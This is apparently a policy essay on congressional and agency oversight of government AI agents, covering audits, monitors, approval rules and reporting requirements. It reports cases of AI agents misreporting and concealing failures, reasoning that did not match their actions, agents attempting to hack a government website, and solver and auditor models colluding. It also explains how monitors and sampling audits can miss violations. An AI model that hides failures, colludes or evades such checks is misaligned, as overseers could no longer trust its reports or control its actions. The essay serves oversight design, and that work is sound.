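An official who uses an AI agent has much the same problem as the legislator who funds the official's agency. The AI agent carries out multi-step tasks with little human direction, and the official sees only part of what it does. Economists call this the principal-agent problem, in which "agent" means anyone who acts on somebody else's behalf. Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, apply it to governments that delegate work to AI. They expect that officials will find it hard to assess how a system reached a decision and will come to depend on it as their own expertise fades, and that the people affected may have no clear way to contest the result.

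Legislators depend on this relationship because an agency's briefing to a committee on work done by AI agents can be no better than what officials know about that work. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo 2026) puts the number of AI uses in federal agencies' latest inventory at 3,611, about three times the number GAO reported in December 2023. Agencies classed 445 of them as high-impact. The count covers every kind of AI, not only AI agents.

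### Progress reports

An AI agent can report at set points, such as when it has drawn up a plan or finished a stage. These reports resemble milestone briefings and share their main weakness, which is that the agent is describing its own work. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, cite research in which agents' reports concealed failures, and other research in which the reasoning agents displayed did not match what had driven their actions. They also mention software developers who treated an agent's plan as a faithful guide to what it would do. A committee makes a similar mistake if it assumes that an AI council meets because one was created.

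*Incentive-Responsive Agents* (Su, 2026) uses a simple model to show why a system's own reports should not determine its rewards. If a system is rewarded whenever it claims success and nobody checks, its best policy is to claim success every time. Su therefore ties rewards to verified outcomes, as the formal models also recommend for officials.

An official's approval of an AI agent can go out of date even when reports from the agent are minutes old instead of months. For *Oversight Structures for Agentic AI in Public-Sector Organizations* (2025), Schmitz, Rystrøm and Batzner interviewed six German officials from six federal, state and municipal agencies. In these agencies, separate units for matters such as data protection and cybersecurity review a project when it changes, for example when it starts to use a new kind of data. Once they approve it, oversight mostly stops. Some staff cut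 back their projects before showing them to these units. Only one official described a body with formal authority specifically over AI.

Schmitz and colleagues conclude that this arrangement can't keep up with AI agents, which produce events much faster than separate units can discuss them. They want the departments that use AI agents to do much of the supervision, with some central oversight. Their evidence is thin, since it comes from six interviews with officials who had all taken a course that one of the researchers coordinated and who mostly described ordinary digital projects. But the briefings in section 1533 miss changes in a system's behavior in the same way.

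### Automatic notices of failure

An organization can learn of failures more easily than a legislature can, because it controls the computer systems in which its AI agents work and does not have to rely on the agents to report their own mistakes. For example, payment software can alert staff whenever an agent requests a payment above its limit, even if the agent's own report omits the request. Congress gets no comparable alerts from inside a federal agency.

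People still have to read the alerts that monitors send. Suppose AI agents take 10,000 actions a day, ten of which break a rule. A monitor that catches all ten but wrongly flags 1% of the others will send about 110 alerts, of which only one in eleven is real. Staff who have dismissed ten false alarms in a row may well dismiss the next alert too. Real monitors also miss some violations, and *Write Once, Check Many* (2026), a paper on auditing the records of AI agents, warns that this can happen without any visible sign. The same year, an outside review found gaps in one developer's monitoring of its own AI agents.

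### Complaints from people and systems

People harmed by an AI agent's decision can report it if they know about the decision and have somewhere to complain. Wuttke and colleagues surveyed people in the United Kingdom about fictional cases in which the government used AI for taxes, welfare and bail. Descriptions that stressed efficiency raised trust in government but lowered people's sense of control. Descriptions that stressed that nobody could assess, reverse or challenge the AI's decisions sharply reduced both. The survey did not test whether people complain, but those who feel they have no control over a decision may see little point in complaining.

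Better explanations could help people decide whether to complain. Caputo proposes replacing the standard letters that deny benefits with individual explanations written by AI. A claimant who learns which medical finding decided her case can see whether the finding is wrong. But AI can write a plausible explanation that does not reflect the actual reason for the decision, so Caputo wants each explanation to cite evidence in the case file and somebody to check the citations.

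The operators of other computer systems can complain too, as Hugging Face did in July 2026, but they may not notice when an AI agent accesses their systems. DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *OpenAI agents accessed Census, SEC data and tried to hack Education website* that OpenAI itself disclosed that its AI agents had targeted government sites.

The most serious difference between AI agents and an ordinary agency concerns insiders who might expose abuse. Peterson (2026), in *AI Governance under Political Turnover*, imagines a leader who wants to turn a regulatory agency quietly against political opponents. In a traditional agency, the leader must persuade many officials to apply the rules selectively and write matching justifications, and any of them may leak the plan. If AI processes the cases and drafts the justifications, far fewer people have to cooperate. The example is hypothetical, but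 it implies that an agency that automates most of its decisions will have fewer potential whistleblowers.

### Checking the logs

Inspection is the oversight channel that improves most when AI agents do the work. An organization can record every action an AI agent takes, which it could never do for its employees' conversations and private judgments. Caputo argues that checking work generally takes less effort than producing it, and that auditors can reuse one test across many systems and cases. If so, the resources needed for oversight could grow more slowly than the complexity of government. Caputo says the proposal fails if the resources needed for audits rise in step with complexity.

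*Write Once, Check Many* describes one way to reduce the work of auditing AI agents. Software turns the long record of an agent's work into a shorter ledger, which auditors can check against many rules without rereading the whole record each time. If the software leaves a fact out of the ledger, every later check will miss it, so the paper advises organizations to keep the full records and have a person read them before making any serious decision.

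An auditor who can't read everything might check a random 5% of an AI agent's actions. She then has a 5% chance of catching a single bad action. If the agent makes the same kind of mistake 20 times, she has about a 64% chance of catching at least one (1 − 0.95^20). The agent would have to repeat the mistake 59 times for that chance to reach 95%. These figures assume that she recognizes every mistake she checks. If she recognizes only half, her chance of catching at least one of the 20 falls to 40%.

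Random audits are therefore good at catching repeated bad behavior, but single grave actions need approval beforehand. To have a 64% chance of catching one bad action, an auditor would have to check 64% of everything the AI agent did, and she might still find it too late. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) points out that some of an AI agent's actions may be impossible to undo.

An organization can combine advance review with random checks without hiring more people. If its agents take 10,000 actions a day, checking a 5% sample at two minutes per action takes nearly 17 hours, more than two people's daily work. If 200 of those actions are high-stakes, such as large payments or the deletion of records, the staff could use the same hours to review all 200 in advance and randomly check 300 of the others, about 3%. The chance of catching an ordinary mistake at least once if it occurs 20 times would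 fall from 64% to 46%, but a person would see every high-stakes action before it happened. That seems a good trade, provided the organization can tell in advance which actions are high-stakes.

Logs show only situations that have already occurred. *Adaptive Probe Design for Auditing AI Agents* (2026) describes a way to choose a limited number of extra tests, aimed at situations that the audited agent would often meet but that the logs rarely contain. In simulations of simple tasks, such as moving around a grid or driving a car, these tests made estimates of performance much more accurate when the logs had little relevant data. The method might help less with office work, which is far more varied.

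### Approval takes attention

Approval in advance protects people only if the person approving is paying attention. Mitchell and colleagues describe "approval fatigue", in which users who must approve one request after another stop looking closely at them. They also revive the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 argument that the more an automated system does, the less practice its operators get, so they are least prepared when they have to take over. The evidence about AI agents is still early and includes users' own accounts of losing concentration, but it agrees with decades of research on automation.

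Staff cuts make the problem worse. In October 2026 an information technology official at the US Department of Agriculture called keeping a human in the loop "untenable" because of cuts (Will, 2026, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is ‘untenable’ due to cuts*). If Congress required a person to approve every action by an AI agent, a department in that position could probably record the approvals but not properly review the actions.

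*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes a narrower rule for governments. Each department would register its AI agents and list the acts each one may take. An agent would have to refer any other act to a named officer before taking it. The officer would see only unusual requests, and legislators would know whom to question. As with permissions in a milestone rule, the weak point is that a department could make the list very broad.

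Review times and rejection rates can reveal rushed approvals, as they could if included in a milestone notice. Caputo suggests checking both through random audits and requiring officials to write down their own reasons for the highest-stakes decisions.

### Why threats work differently

Of the four conditions that help a legislator learn from an informant, verification applies best to AI agents. Apparent effort is a poor signal, because an AI agent can easily produce a long report that looks careful. Officials also can't assume that an AI agent shares their goals, because its behavior depends on training they usually did not control.

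The usefulness of penalties depends on how an organization applies them. Kolt observes in *Governing AI Agents* (2025) that the law of delegation relies on people's self-interest, which AI agents arguably lack. That law also mainly targets disloyalty, whereas AI agents often fail because they can't do the task. If a customer service AI agent gives wrong answers about an unfamiliar policy, threatening it with a penalty won't teach it the policy.

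Several experiments suggest that threats in a model's instructions do very little to change its behavior. In *Honesty over Accuracy*, Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025) gave 11 leading models of the time test questions worth one point each. The models could answer "I don't know" for zero points, and were told they would lose up to 100 points for a wrong answer. With a 100-point penalty, a model should answer only when it is more than 99% sure. The models typically declined to answer less than 1% of the time and got more than 10% of the answers wrong.

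Su ran 240 trials with two models and found that mentioning incentives in the instructions had no detectable effect on success. Giving the models more resources raised success on the hardest tasks from 60% to 100%, at nearly five times the cost. Both studies measured performance, not lying. *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent* (2026) did test models for manipulation, and it also found that merely telling a model how it would be graded did not change its behavior in any of the four tasks where the researchers tried it.

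Penalties during training change a model's behavior. When Mohamadi and colleagues trained a small model with a one-point penalty for wrong answers, its error rate on logic puzzles fell from 15% to below 2%. With a 20-point penalty, the model answered "I don't know" to everything.

Harsher penalties can also weaken auditing. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (Agarwal, Lin and colleagues, 2026) models a system that solves problems and another that audits it. The solver gains something from a persuasive wrong answer, and each check reduces the auditor's reward. In equilibrium, where neither can do better by changing its behavior alone, the auditor's rate of checking equals the solver's gain from a wrong answer divided by the difference between the solver's rewards for passing and failing an audit. If the gain is 1 and the difference is 5, the auditor checks 20% of answers. If a harsher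 penalty doubles the difference to 10, the auditor checks 10%. The solver's rate of good answers stays the same, because it depends on the auditor's rewards.

The equilibrium is unstable, so Agarwal and colleagues keep adjusting the rewards during training. In tests with a small coding model, this cut false answers by up to 52%. The argument also applies to human auditors whose workload depends on how much they expect to find. A legislature that raises the fine for false reports should therefore also set a minimum number of audits.

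Most agencies use models that somebody else trained, so they can't apply penalties of this kind, but they can penalize people and companies. *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* (Gabison and Xian, 2025) explains that under American law, someone who fails to take reasonable care in supervising those who act for them can be liable for the resulting harm, and it applies the same reasoning to AI agents. For a government program, the equivalent would be a named official who answers for the AI agent's conduct and a contract that makes the supplier pay for hiding known faults.

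### Copies that check copies

An agency may run thousands of copies of one model, which spreads an error to every case but also makes some errors easier to correct. Caputo points out that when a court overturns one official's decision, the other officials may go on as before, but a correction to a shared system reaches every case it handles.

Uniformity is a greater problem when copies of a model check one another. Suppose two reviewers each miss one bad action in five. If their mistakes are unrelated, both will miss only one in 25. Two copies of one model may miss the same actions, and then the second review adds nothing. Random sampling doesn't help either, because the reviewer would pass those actions whenever they were sampled. Agarwal and colleagues add that a solver and an auditor may collude.

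Lupia and McCubbins recommend setting informants against one another, which requires informants that really differ. An agency could use another developer's model as the reviewer, but developers may train on similar data, so their models could share some errors. People should recheck what the reviewing model flags and some of what it passes.

### What agencies could tell legislators

Legislators first need to know which AI agents an agency has, and agencies have been slow to disclose much simpler facts. GAO found in 2026 that the Small Business Administration did not publish its first inventory of AI uses until that March, although the government had been developing the requirement since 2020. Officials could not explain the delay, citing missing documentation and staff turnover. FedScoop's *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (2026) reports that the agency's inspector general also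 wanted it to classify high-impact uses better.

Outsiders can sometimes check an inventory without the agency's help. *Government AI Use as a Monitoring Primitive* (2026) looked for signs of AI-assisted writing in ten series of public documents from American and Chinese government-related sources. There were almost none in 2021, but by 2026 four of the ten series showed statistically significant signs. Committee staff could ask an agency about such signs if its inventory lists no writing tools. The method would miss an AI agent that approves payments but publishes nothing.

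Congress could require agencies that use AI agents to report the following:

| What the agency reports | When | How someone could check it |
|---|---|---|
| Each AI agent's purpose, model version, permitted acts and responsible official | On a register that the agency keeps current | Compare the register with contracts and system permissions |
| A change that materially alters an AI agent's results | Within 30 days | Rerun a fixed set of cases on the old and new versions |
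| A grave action that went ahead without the required approval | Within 72 hours of the log entry | Search the logs for such actions |
| Number of actions, share checked at random and violations found | Every quarter | Have another team recheck part of the sample |
| Number of approvals and rejections, and the time spent on each | Every quarter | Compare the figures with the logs |
| Complaints received and decisions reversed | Every quarter | Interview some of the people who complained |

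The deadline for reporting a grave action should start when the action is logged, because a deadline that starts at discovery would reward an agency for not looking. The notice of a material change adapts a proposal by Caputo, whose example is an update that substantially changes how many disability claims an agency approves. The agency would set the threshold for notice in advance and measure changes against a fixed original version, as is done with weapons costs.

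The number of violations means little without the share of actions checked. Three violations in a random 5% sample suggest about 60 in all. An agency that checks a random 500 of 10,000 actions and finds no violations still can't rule out, with 95% confidence, that there were nearly 60. A committee that saw only "no violations found" might think the AI agents had a perfect record.

All of these checks require access to records. FedScoop's *Agencies largely stonewall GAO on audit of DOGE’s data practices* (2026) reports that four agencies gave GAO incomplete information for an 18-month audit of DOGE, the Trump administration's cost-cutting team, and two others did not engage with the auditors. Even willing agencies may have poor records. FedScoop's *Data documentation for IRS’s AI use cases is lacking, watchdog finds* (2026) reports that the tax agency tracked data quality checks for high-impact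 AI inconsistently. Congress could order agencies to keep complete logs for a set period and to write GAO's access into every contract with an AI supplier. Keeping logs for one year would be too short, since GAO's audit of the Pentagon's Responsible AI work took more than two years.

Peterson's model is a reason not to give everyone in an agency the details of the checks. Stable criteria and good records help overseers detect violations, but insiders can also use them to learn what passes review. A later administration could revise an improper decision until it passed the inherited checks. Peterson suggests separating the people who evaluate decisions from those who carry them out, and limiting how often officials can resubmit a decision. Agencies could also report how many decisions passed only after repeated submissions.

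Congressional staff would need help with all this material. Caputo proposes an AI tool that GAO or the Congressional Research Service could run, which would let staff ask questions about an agency's records in plain language. If the agency used AI to write those records, the tool should run on a different model, and staff should look up the log entries it cites before a member relies on its answer at a hearing.
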